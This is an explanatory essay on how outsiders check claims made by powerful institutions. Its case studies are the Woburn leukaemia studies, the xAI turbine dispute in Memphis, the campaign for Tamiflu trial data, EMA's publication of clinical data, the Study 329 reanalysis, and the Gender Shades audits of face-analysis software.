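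These checks helped but could not rule out bias. In another commentary, Shanna Swan and James Robins suggested that parents may have worried less about pregnancies after the wells closed, which would weaken the comparison with those years. Lagakos and colleagues had not looked for illnesses that parents failed to report. At a waste site in Riverside, California, investigators had recently found that two-thirds of the miscarriages and low birth weights reported in the area most likely to be exposed were mistakes, compared with none of those in the comparison area. Nobody showed that this had happened in Woburn. The birth-defect results had another weakness, because MacMahon found that 14 of the 18 "eye and ear" cases, some of them just crossed eyes, were not birth defects under the standard international classification.

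Recall bias can't explain the leukaemia result, because doctors had diagnosed the children and engineers had estimated the exposure. The problem was that everybody already knew the cases clustered in East Woburn, so living near the East Woburn post office would probably also have been associated with leukaemia. Walter Rogan, of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, compared the analysis to firing at a wall and then painting a target around the holes. Swan and Robins said that the model should have included a separate term for living in East Woburn, but they suspected that this would overlap too much with drinking the water for the two effects to be separated.

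One way around the problem is to check whether children who got more of the water had a higher risk. The detailed exposure scores gave a positive trend, but MacMahon calculated that they implied only a doubling of risk for the average exposed child, less than the threefold difference from the crude comparison. If the water were the cause, the more accurate measure should normally have shown a stronger effect. The tests also rested on 17 cases, only nine of them exposed, and Ross Prentice, a statistician in Seattle, found that leaving out one child turned a borderline trend into very weak evidence. The p-value, which is the probability of a trend at least this strong if the water had no effect, rose from .06 to .42.

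The estimated exposures also gave reason to doubt that the water had caused the leukaemia. Swan and Robins calculated that a worker exposed to trichloroethylene at the legal limit would take in about 1,000 times as much per day as a resident drinking three litres of Woburn's water, and studies of adult workers had not found large increases in leukaemia. But those studies revealed little about the risk to children or fetuses, and the wells may have been much more contaminated before 1979. Prentice judged the evidence on leukaemia "suggestive, but not strong," which seems about right given what was known in 1986.

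### The second state study and the lawsuit

The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997) re-examined the question with a better model of the water system. It compared 21 children diagnosed between 1969 and 1989 with healthy children from the city's school records, two for each case, matched on sex, race and date of birth. It looked separately at exposure before conception, during pregnancy and after birth. The table gives the odds ratios, which compare the odds of exposure among sick and healthy children. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the interval shows roughly how far the true value could lie from the estimate.

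| Period of exposure to wells G and H | Odds ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before conception | 2.61 | 0.47 to 14.37 |
| During pregnancy | 8.33 | 0.73 to 94.67 |
| Birth to diagnosis | 1.18 | 0.28 to 5.05 |
| Whole period | 2.39 | 0.54 to 10.59 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these ratios is statistically significant alone. But the risk rose with the amount of water the mother's home received during pregnancy, and that trend was significant. The investigators concluded that leukaemia in Woburn was associated with mothers' potential exposure to the wells, particularly during pregnancy.

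This supported the residents' theory, with two reservations. First, the 1986 analysis had used each child's cumulative exposure since birth, but the 1997 study found almost no link with exposure after birth, so the two studies both implicate the wells but differ on when the water did its damage. Second, the 1997 data also linked leukaemia to breastfeeding, with a statistically significant odds ratio of about 10 that the investigators could not explain. With 21 cases, a ratio that large can easily be due to chance. The chemical objection has weakened somewhat since then, because the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified trichloroethylene as a human carcinogen in 2012, mainly on evidence about kidney cancer.

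In May 1982, several of the families had sued companies with land near the wells, and they planned to use the telephone survey as evidence, as The Harvard Crimson's *SPH Study To Be Used As Evidence* reported at the time. The jury never considered the survey because the court had divided the trial into three stages and completed only one, according to Northern Kentucky University's *Spatial Analysis in Public Health*. The jury cleared Beatrice Foods but allowed the case against the chemical company W. R. Grace to continue, and Grace then settled for $8 million. In 1988 Grace pleaded guilty to giving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) false information about the chemicals it had used in Woburn, which a survey of residents' health could not have uncovered.

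### Popular epidemiology

The sociologist Phil Brown coined the term "popular epidemiology" for what happened in Woburn and in similar places, such as Love Canal in New York State, where lay people gathered data about disease in their community and recruited experts to help them find the cause. His *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* (1992) examines how residents and professionals differ over what counts as good data and how much statistical significance to demand. Scientists usually try hard to avoid reporting an effect that isn't there, but parents whose children may be drinking contaminated water would rather risk a false alarm than wait. Swan and Robins, both professionals, thought the parents' attitude was also the prudent one for public health.

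Brown was sympathetic to the residents, and Edwin Mikkelsen, his co-author on a book about Woburn, had been a consultant to the families suing. Even so, the term describes the division of labour fairly well. Residents noticed the cluster, proposed the cause and supplied hundreds of hours of unpaid work. State engineers worked out where the water went, and university statisticians designed the analysis. The residents needed this help, but the wells might never have been investigated without them.

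Local people sometimes know things that official experts have missed. *Bringing Local Knowledge into Environmental Decision Making*, by Corburn, adopts a definition of local knowledge as knowledge that doesn't owe its origin or standing to professional methods. Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, studied a well-known example among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986 rain brought radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident down on their hills, and the government banned the sale of sheep from the affected farms. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, because their models were based on lowland clay soils, which lock caesium away. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, grass could still take it up, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. The farmers hadn't known about the soil chemistry either, but they knew how sheep respond to being confined.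 When scientists fenced some in to test a mineral that might absorb caesium, farmers warned them that animals used to roaming the open hills would lose condition in pens. The scientists ignored this advice and later had to abandon the experiment.

### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

In 2024 xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in South Memphis, near historically Black neighbourhoods, and powered it partly with gas turbines. These emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, and formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The dispute that followed was about these emissions rather than the behaviour of Grok, the chatbot that Colossus helps to run. It still shows what outsiders can do when a technology company and local officials control most of the information about a site.

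xAI started the turbines without a permit, under an exemption that lasted 364 days, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. It later applied to the county health department for permission to run 15. Neighbours could not enter the site or inspect its fuel records. On 9 April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a non-profit law firm, had the site photographed from a plane with the help of SouthWings, a group of volunteer pilots, and counted 35 turbines. KeShaun Pearson, the director of Memphis Community Against Pollution, took the number to the county commissioners.

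Days later, the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. An idle turbine looks much like a working one in an ordinary photograph, so SELC and SouthWings flew over again with a thermal camera. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk's xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that the images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat. Amanda Garcia, an SELC attorney, complained that people shouldn't need a flyover to find out what was going on down the road.

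SELC was campaigning against the site, but its images are easy to check, and a turbine in storage does not give off that much heat. The main limitation is that a thermal image records only a few minutes. The flight came after the mayor's statement, so in principle xAI could have started 18 more turbines in between, but that is a weak defence of a statement that the extra turbines were idle. The images also could not show what was coming out of the exhausts, so SELC's claim that the turbines were probably the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in Memphis was an estimate.

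### The city's air tests and the permit

The city responded in June 2025 by having its contractor sample the air at three places on two days. Officials announced that the contractor had found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it tested for. SELC objected that the sampling was too brief and left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

Leaving out ozone was a serious gap. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form ozone when they react with other pollutants in sunlight, often some distance downwind. Low readings of other chemicals near the site therefore would not rule it out. Results from two days of sampling also depend heavily on the wind and on how hard the turbines are working. The tests were some evidence against an immediate danger at those three places, but they could not show that the turbines were harmless over a year or how many were running.

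In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The company removed the other 20, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The data centre still used gas. It is hard to say how much the campaigners contributed to these changes, because xAI had been building a substation to draw more electricity from the grid and might have removed some turbines anyway. Patrick Anderson, another SELC attorney, said in Floodlight's *A different set of rules* that his organisation had hoped the health department would step in over the unpermitted turbines, and that it never did.

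### Over the state line in Southaven

xAI was already planning a second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. In May 2025 SELC obtained documents showing that the company was considering between 40 and 90 turbines for it, as it announced in Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk's xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025). The company put the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile away across the state line. Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted that they needed no air permit because they sat on trailers, which made them "mobile" and "temporary". In January 2026 the EPA took the opposite position on such turbines, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

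The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary on 14 April 2026, with SELC and the environmental law group Earthjustice as its lawyers. In its complaint, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines and estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) stresses that these are allegations. The emissions figure is a calculation, because nobody outside the company had measured what the turbines actually emitted. By October the site had 69 turbines.

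In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the data centre was a matter of national security, because the armed forces use Grok, and that the federal government could end a private lawsuit under the Clean Air Act. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but refused to dismiss it. According to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026), she wrote that Congress had meant to let individuals sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the law. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's attempt to end the case and ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan.

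That removed the company's main excuse for having no permit, but it was not a final judgment. In early November the judge had yet to decide whether to order xAI to stop using the turbines while the case continued. The company had said in August that it would replace them with a larger, permitted power plant. Tom's Hardware expected the replacement to take at least a year (*SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, 2026). Mississippi's regulator still maintained that xAI was complying with state rules, and had given it five more months to run some of the turbines beyond the usual one-year limit.

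### Proving a count and proving a cause

In Memphis, checking the mayor's claim that 15 turbines were running took no statistics, because the thermal images showed 33 hot ones. In Woburn, the entire excess of leukaemia between 1969 and 1979 was about seven children. Any analysis of so few cases will be shaky, however careful, and more interviews could not have helped because there were no more cases to find. Such a disease also takes years to appear, and by then people have moved house and nobody can test the water they drank.

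Memphis residents would face the same problem if they tried to prove that the turbines had made them ill. SELC notes that people near Colossus already have a cancer risk four times the national average, but the turbines can't explain that figure because they arrived in 2024. Asthma rates would change sooner, but asthma is common and has many causes, and the neighbourhood also contains factories and another gas-fired power plant. Researchers would need medical records from before and after the turbines started, and from similar neighbourhoods without turbines.

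The NAACP doesn't have to prove any of this to show that xAI broke the permit rules. The Clean Air Act requires certain pollution sources to have a permit before they operate, so the lawsuit depends mainly on whether the turbines ran and whether they needed one. The Woburn families were suing over illness, and to win they would have had to persuade a jury that the water caused it. A permit rule makes a company much easier to challenge from outside, because outsiders have to prove a violation rather than harm. But if the NAACP won in Southaven, that would not establish that the turbines had made anyone ill.

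## The campaign for the Tamiflu trial data

The researchers who questioned Tamiflu, an influenza drug sold by the Swiss company Roche, knew that Roche had run randomised trials and kept the detailed results. They were trained to analyse such results, so access was almost their only problem. In Woburn, by contrast, the crucial data did not exist, because nobody had tested the wells for solvents before 1979. Outside experts who want to check an AI developer's private test results are in much the same position as the Tamiflu researchers.

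### Hayashi's comment

Tamiflu (oseltamivir) went on sale in 1999. Governments stockpiled it in case of a pandemic, and the United States alone had spent nearly $1.5 billion by the time swine flu spread in 2009. American health officials expected the drug to keep people out of hospital and save lives. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most, and perhaps all, of these expectations to Laurent Kaiser and colleagues' 2003 pooled analysis of ten Roche trials.

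The Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on the same analysis. Its 2008 review stated that Tamiflu reduced the odds of lower respiratory complications, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, by about two-thirds. In July 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, sent Cochrane a comment pointing out that the reviewers had taken this figure from Kaiser without analysing the data themselves. Cohen (2009), in *Complications*, reprinted his objections. Only two of the ten trials had appeared as full journal articles. Seven were available only as conference papers or abstracts, and Kaiser's source for the last was "data on file" at Roche. Four of Kaiser's co-authors worked for Roche and another was its paid consultant. Hayashi also noted that the two published trials showed no significant reduction in these complications, so the result depended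 mainly on the eight that had not been published in full.

Hayashi had found this using only published documents. Tom Jefferson was leading an update of the review that the British and Australian governments had asked for, and he had expected to learn nothing new about whether the drug worked. His team now tried to reproduce Kaiser's result but couldn't, because it had no data for the individual trials. CIDRAP's *Review renews questions about oseltamivir benefits* describes the 2009 update as inconclusive for this reason.

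The FDA had the trial reports when it approved Tamiflu. It concluded that Roche had not shown that the drug reduced complications, and it required the label to say so. In 2000 it cited Roche for claiming otherwise. But European and Australian regulators accepted the claim that Tamiflu reduced complications, and other American health agencies repeated it. Outsiders could read the FDA's label but could not see enough of the evidence to judge which regulator was right.

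### Roche's reasons for refusing

Roche first declined Jefferson's request in October 2009, saying that another independent group was already working on a similar analysis. It then offered the data under an agreement that would have required the Cochrane team to keep both the data and the agreement's existence secret. The team refused to sign because readers of a systematic review should be able to see where the numbers came from.

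The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published the inconclusive update on 8 December 2009 together with Cohen's investigation. Roche replied in the journal that it welcomed scrutiny of its data by suitable outsiders, and promised to release full study reports for the ten trials within days. The reviewers received about 3,200 pages, only part of those reports. They took some time to notice that the reports were incomplete, and Roche later cited their apparent satisfaction as a reason for sending nothing more.

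Doshi and colleagues published Roche's later explanations alongside their own replies. In August 2010 Roche questioned the reviewers' independence and complained that they were copying journalists into their emails. The reviewers asked for details of the alleged bias but never got a direct response. Roche also asked to see a full analysis plan. The reviewers thought this was reasonable and sent one that December. In April 2011 Roche told them, "You have all the detail you need to undertake a review", and said that assessing a medicine's benefits and risks was the job of regulators.

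Companies can have good reasons for withholding trial records. The records might identify patients or reveal trade secrets, and a hostile analyst could search thousands of tables for an alarming result. Doshi and colleagues proposed removing personal details to protect patients and making analysts publish their plans in advance to guard against such searches. They had found no commercially sensitive information in the Tamiflu reports they had seen. Roche's argument about regulators was weaker than it sounded, since the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which approves drugs for the European Union, did not have the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

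### What a clinical study report contains

A clinical study report is the document a company writes for regulators about a trial. It follows roughly the same order as a journal article but runs to hundreds or thousands of pages. It includes the protocol and its amendments, the statistical analysis plan, and long tables of results. A reader can compare what the investigators planned to measure with what they reported, which a ten-page journal article seldom allows.

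IQWiG, the German agency that evaluates drugs, checked documents from 16 drug assessments for 12 basic items, such as how the investigators randomised patients and what adverse events occurred. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, the study reports gave complete information on 90 per cent of the items, compared with 46 per cent for journal articles and 51 per cent for entries in public trial registries.

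For Tamiflu, the reports disclosed serious adverse events in trials whose published articles had not mentioned any. They also described what was in the placebo capsules, which matters because an ingredient that upsets the stomach would hide some of the drug's side effects. The reports showed that investigators could classify a case of pneumonia either as a complication of influenza or as an adverse event. Complications are used to measure the drug's benefits and adverse events to measure its harms, so this choice can change the result even if no patients are made up or left out.

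### Getting the reports

The EMA had treated study reports as confidential. It changed its position in 2010, after two Danish researchers, Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, complained to the European Ombudsman about the agency's refusal to release reports on diet drugs. Jefferson's team made a freedom of information request and in 2011 received tens of thousands of pages on Tamiflu. The material was incomplete, and the team still needed the rest from Roche.

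In 2012 the *BMJ* began to publish its correspondence with Roche and with public health agencies, so readers could see which questions had gone unanswered. The following year Roche agreed to release its study reports with some redactions. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) did the same for Relenza, a rival drug of the same class. No court had ordered either company to do this. The effect of the publicity is hard to separate from that of the EMA's new openness, which meant Roche could no longer keep all the reports private.

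By then, almost four years had passed since Hayashi's comment. The swine flu pandemic had ended in August 2010, so the full evidence came too late to guide the use of Tamiflu against it.

### The 2014 review

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) used study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. It included 20 trials of Tamiflu, with 9,623 participants, and 26 of Relenza. In adults with flu-like illness, Tamiflu shortened symptoms by 16.8 hours, from about 7 days to 6.3.

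The reviewers found no convincing effect on hospital admissions among adults. Hospitals admitted 38 of the 2,663 people who took the drug (1.4 per cent) and 32 of the 1,731 who took a placebo (1.8 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients on Tamiflu reported less pneumonia, but most trials had not confirmed the diagnosis, and the effect was not significant in the trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. For every 28 adults treated, one extra person felt nauseous, and for every 22, one extra person vomited.

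Roche rejected the conclusions on the day they appeared. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Tamiflu spat* (2014), a company spokesman complained that the reviewers had asked for patient-level data from 77 trials but used only summary tables from 20 study reports. The reviewers called Roche's position disingenuous. The objection about the number of trials was weak, because Roche had told the reviewers in 2011 that many of the additional studies involved healthy volunteers and were unlikely to be useful in a pooled analysis. The point about patient-level data was more serious. With a separate record for each person, an analyst can define outcomes the same way across trials and examine particular groups of patients, which summary tables often don't permit.

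Other critics thought the reviewers had defined evidence too narrowly. Nature's *Tamiflu report comes under fire* cites a study of 30,000 people hospitalised during the swine flu pandemic, in which Tamiflu and similar drugs were associated with 25 per cent lower mortality. Cochrane left it out because the researchers had observed ordinary care instead of assigning treatment at random. Ben Cowling, an influenza epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, found that hard to justify when there were so few trials. But observational studies can easily make a drug look more effective than it is. For instance, a patient who dies before doctors have time to prescribe anything counts as untreated unless the analysts correct for it. Cochrane had good reason not to mix the two kinds of evidence, but the trials mostly involved people who were not very ill, so its review could not show whether Tamiflu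 helps people who are.

### The Lancet analysis

A more favourable result followed in January 2015. Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015), in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, analysed individual records from nine Roche trials with 4,328 patients. The money came from the Multiparty Group for Advice on Science, a foundation, through what the paper's acknowledgments, as quoted by CEBM (2015), call an unrestricted grant from Roche. The acknowledgments add that neither the foundation nor Roche had any role in the analysis or in the decision to publish. Roche did supply the data and answer questions about them. (CEBM is the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford, whose director, Carl Heneghan, was a co-author of the Cochrane review.)

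The table compares the two analyses for adults. "Extra" means the difference in percentage points between the drug and placebo groups.

| Result | Jefferson and colleagues | Dobson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved, all patients | 16.8 hours | 17.8 hours |
| Time saved, confirmed influenza | Not used for conclusions | 25.2 hours |
| Hospital admissions, drug and placebo | 1.4% and 1.8% (all patients) | 0.6% and 1.7% (confirmed influenza) |
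| Extra nausea | 3.7 points | 3.7 points |
| Extra vomiting | 4.6 points | 4.7 points |

When the two teams measured the same outcome in the same kind of patient, they got almost the same result. Most of the disagreement came from which patients they counted and what they accepted as a complication.

Trials of influenza drugs enrol people who seem to have flu, and laboratory tests later show that many of them had something else. Dobson and colleagues drew their main conclusions from the patients with confirmed influenza, which is a sensible way to test whether the drug works against the virus. Jefferson's team analysed everyone, because doctors rarely test before prescribing. It also objected to relying on confirmed cases, because the trials identified many infections by a rise in antibodies, and patients on Tamiflu were about 8 per cent less likely to show one. If the drug itself affects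 the test, the patients counted as infected in the two groups may not be comparable, even though the trials were properly randomised. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the result.

The two teams also disagreed about complications. Dobson and colleagues counted lower respiratory complications that led to antibiotics more than 48 hours after a patient joined the trial, and found them in 4.9 per cent of infected patients on Tamiflu and 8.7 per cent of those on placebo. The Japanese doctors Kubo, Otsu and Komiya broke these down, in a letter CEBM summarised that September, into 143 cases of bronchitis, 30 of pneumonia and five other infections. Bronchitis usually doesn't need antibiotics, so the measure partly reflects doctors' prescribing habits. Heneghan objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new meta-analysis investigating effectiveness and side-effects of Tamiflu*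 that the trials had diagnosed pneumonia from patients' reports and doctors' judgement, without requiring an X-ray.

Ryan Radecki compared five trials that both teams had analysed and found different numbers of hospital admissions in the Lancet paper and the Cochrane review. Dobson's team had worked from patient records on Roche's secure website for the Lancet paper, while the Cochrane team had used more than 100,000 pages of study reports. Doshi, Heneghan and Jefferson complained that Dobson's other listed sources, which included conference abstracts, lacked the detail to show how doctors had diagnosed complications. Dobson and her co-authors replied that individual patient data gave the most robust design for resolving the controversy.

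Jefferson also criticised the Lancet's press release for not mentioning Roche's funding. Heneghan cited a count of earlier reviews of these drugs. Seven of eight assessments by researchers with financial conflicts of interest were favourable, compared with five of 29 by researchers without them. Those figures are a reason to examine the Lancet paper closely, but they don't show that Roche's money changed its results, because companies may prefer to fund people who already think well of the drug. Jefferson and Heneghan had no product to sell, but they too had spent years defending their own conclusion.

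### What remained in dispute

Kevin McConway, a statistician at the Open University, thought that the two analyses broadly agreed and that the Lancet paper was a careful addition. Peter Openshaw, an influenza researcher at Imperial College London who had received fees from other drug companies, took it as proof that Roche had not been hiding anything terrible. He was largely right, but governments had bought Tamiflu mainly to prevent serious illness, and the evidence that it did so was weaker than Roche had claimed.

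If the Lancet figure for hospital admissions is right, treating 1,000 people with influenza keeps 11 of them out of hospital. If only 30 per cent of people with flu-like symptoms have influenza, treating 1,000 people with those symptoms prevents about three admissions and, going by the same paper, makes about 47 extra people vomit. Someone with a weak heart might accept that trade-off while a healthy 25-year-old might not, and they can't decide from better data alone. Dobson and her co-authors also said, in LSHTM's *Study suggests Tamiflu reduces length of symptoms, complications, and hospital admissions*, that the benefits needed to be weighed carefully against the nausea and vomiting.

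The trials were also too small to settle whether Tamiflu reduced hospital admissions, even with full access to the study reports. Investigators would need about 6,400 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in admissions from 1.8 to 1.2 per cent. The adult trials that Jefferson and colleagues pooled had 2,663 patients in one group and 1,731 in the other.

By 2016 the two sides agreed that Tamiflu shortens influenza in otherwise healthy people by up to a day, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. They still disagreed about how it does so, and no existing trial could show its effect on severe illness. The review nevertheless recommended keeping stocks for severely ill patients, based on observational studies. In 2017 the World Health Organization moved Tamiflu to a lower category on its list of essential medicines.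 In responses to the *BMJ*'s report *WHO downgrades status of oseltamivir*, some doctors objected that the trials had never been designed to measure hospital admissions or deaths.

### Policy 0070

The EMA now publishes many study reports without waiting for a request. Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, it posts the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine throughout the EU. EMA's *Clinical data publication* explains that a package normally includes the study reports with their protocols and statistical methods. Companies must remove details that could identify patients. They may propose to black out commercial secrets, but they must justify each redaction, and the agency generally doesn't consider clinical data commercially confidential. Anyone who registers and accepts the terms of use can read the files.

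Publication began in October 2016 and covered 50 medicines in its first year. According to Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data*, it largely stopped from 2018 because the agency was preparing to move from London to Amsterdam, and the pandemic then extended the pause for everything except COVID-19 products. The agency restarted in September 2023 with medicines containing new active substances. Kirkegaard (2025), a regulatory consultant, reports that since April 2025 the policy has also covered major new uses of existing medicines, as well as applications that the agency rejected or the company withdrew. In *Clinical data publication*, Quigley (2024) presented the agency's plan, which left out generic drugs and biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) and set a deadline of 120 days after the agency's scientific opinion.

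A large amount of material is now available. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* record 5,370 documents, with about 2.4 million pages, from 92 regulatory procedures. Older material is harder to get. The policy excludes applications submitted before 2015, so it would not have made Roche's original Tamiflu reports public. Quigley proposed releasing the backlog from the suspended years only on request. In 2025 the agency received 732 requests for documents of all kinds. It refused only 14 that year, but at the end of the year it had not started work on 421 queued requests. Drug companies made nearly half of the year's requests and academics fewer than a fifth.

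### Study 329

The published packages contain a blank sample of the form on which investigators record each patient's symptoms, but not the completed forms. Researchers needed the completed forms to re-examine Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in teenagers. A 2001 article had described the drug as safe and effective for them. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug's maker, GSK, for fraud, and the settlement forced the company to publish its trial reports, including more than 6,000 pages on this study. GSK later let a team including the Australian psychiatrist Jon Jureidini see about 77,000 pages of completed forms, but only through a remote connection. The researcher who read them could not print or download anything and had to copy details by hand. Jureidini and Nardo (2014), in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*,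 complained about the system during the work. Shannon (2014), in *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis*, replied for the company that he was sorry about their difficulties and that it had built the system to help researchers. The team eventually reviewed the forms of 34 per cent of the 275 participants, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*.

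The reanalysis, published in 2015, concluded that paroxetine was neither effective nor safe for this age group. The BMJ reported that the team counted 481 adverse events among patients on the drug, compared with 265 in the original article, and 11 cases of suicidal or self-injuring behaviour instead of five. Some of the difference arose because the original investigators had recorded some suicidal behaviour as "mood lability". The journal that printed the 2001 article did not attach a formal warning until 2025, after the lawyer George Murgatroyd sued its owner and its publisher, Elsevier. A judge dismissed that case in March 2026 because Murgatroyd had no standing under the consumer law he relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The journalist Maryanne Demasi reports in *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited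 Study 329* that he has since sued again, this time to make Elsevier warn customers before they pay to read the article.

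## Testing face analysis and other systems through their public interfaces

Anyone with an account can test software that a company sells over the internet, and that access is enough to check some claims. In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold these programs to other businesses along with other face-analysis tools. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research by the time the results appeared, but the test relied on services that any customer could use.

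*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed that gender classification programs worked better on some people than on others, though a customer might have assumed that they worked about equally well on everyone. The sellers had claimed very little. Their documentation gave no results on standard gender classification tests and did not say which photographs they had used to train the software. Microsoft warned that its service "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

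### Portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians

The existing collections of test photographs could easily have hidden the problem. In one that the US government intended to be geographically diverse, only 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women. A program could get all of them wrong and still score 95 per cent overall.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and people in the African and Nordic countries tend to have skin colours towards opposite ends of the human range. The portraits were free to use and mostly well lit, with the subject facing the camera. That made the test fairly easy, so a company could not plausibly blame its errors on bad pictures.

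Three people, including the two researchers, labelled each portrait by sex and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. Judging skin type from a photograph is imprecise, so the researchers merged the types into two groups, lighter (I to III) and darker (IV to VI). They inferred sex from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the programs did. The table shows how often each program was wrong.

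| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, and IBM's program misclassified roughly 94 of them. The gap between their error rate and that of lighter-skinned men is too large to be due to chance. A buyer who saw only that Microsoft's program was right 93.7 per cent of the time overall would have had no reason to suspect such a gap.

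Picture quality was a more serious alternative explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. The researchers therefore looked at South Africa alone, whose portraits were consistent and showed both darker- and lighter-skinned members. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Only 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, but if the program had been as likely to misclassify them, it would have had less than one chance in a thousand of getting all 27 right.

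The test could not show why the programs failed. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might not be the whole cause, because it could be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs. To find out, they would have needed the training data, which the companies had not released.

### Did publicity make the companies improve?

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall rate by 5.7 to 8.3 points. IBM's program improved least for darker-skinned women, and the new version still misclassified about 17 per cent of them.

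The researchers also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4 per cent of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5 per cent, about as badly as the named companies had done a year earlier. Publicity may explain why the named companies had since improved.

The comparison does not prove that the audit caused the companies' response, mainly because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017. Both might have improved a great deal from an even worse start. There were also only five companies, and the researchers had not chosen at random which to name. A commentary in Communications of the ACM likewise says that the study "does not prove" a causal link. It mentions a blog post, published after the audit, in which Microsoft described changing its training data and testing so that the software would perform comparably across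 skin tones and sexes. That post and the speed of all three updates make publicity a likely cause, at least in Microsoft's case.

The size of the improvement is also a little uncertain. Buolamwini and Gebru had made their photographs available for download, so a company could have adjusted its program to do well on those faces. Neither audit could rule this out. New portraits would have better tested whether the programs had improved for people in general, but they would have made the results from the two years harder to compare.

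The second audit established that much lower error rates were possible, which made it hard for sellers to argue that the technology couldn't do better on darker-skinned women.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the findings in January 2019. Matt Wood, who was in charge of AI at its cloud-computing division, argued that the researchers had confused facial analysis with facial recognition. Facial analysis describes a face, for example as male or smiling. Facial recognition compares a face with others to identify someone, and this use worried people because Amazon was selling its software, Rekognition, to the police. Wood said that nobody could draw conclusions about facial recognition from a test of facial analysis.

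He also complained about thresholds. A recognition program gives each possible match a score, and the user sets the threshold, which is the lowest score that counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Amazon recommended 99 per cent for police work and said that the researchers had not followed its guidance. It added that it had found no significant differences in accuracy between ethnic groups when it tested a newer version.

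Wood was right that an error rate for guessing sex does not measure how often a system misidentifies suspects. His point about thresholds was weaker, because the 99 per cent recommendation was for matching faces, which the audit had not tested. That point was a better answer to the American Civil Liberties Union, which had reported in 2018 that Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots when set to Amazon's default threshold of 80 per cent.

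Buolamwini replied that the two tasks rely on related techniques, so a large bias in one is a good reason to check the other. She had tested the version that Amazon was selling in August 2018, and Amazon's later internal results were no use to outsiders, who couldn't examine them. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early police customer, told Gizmodo that it did not use the recommended threshold or any other. In April 2019, AI researchers including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio published a letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police.

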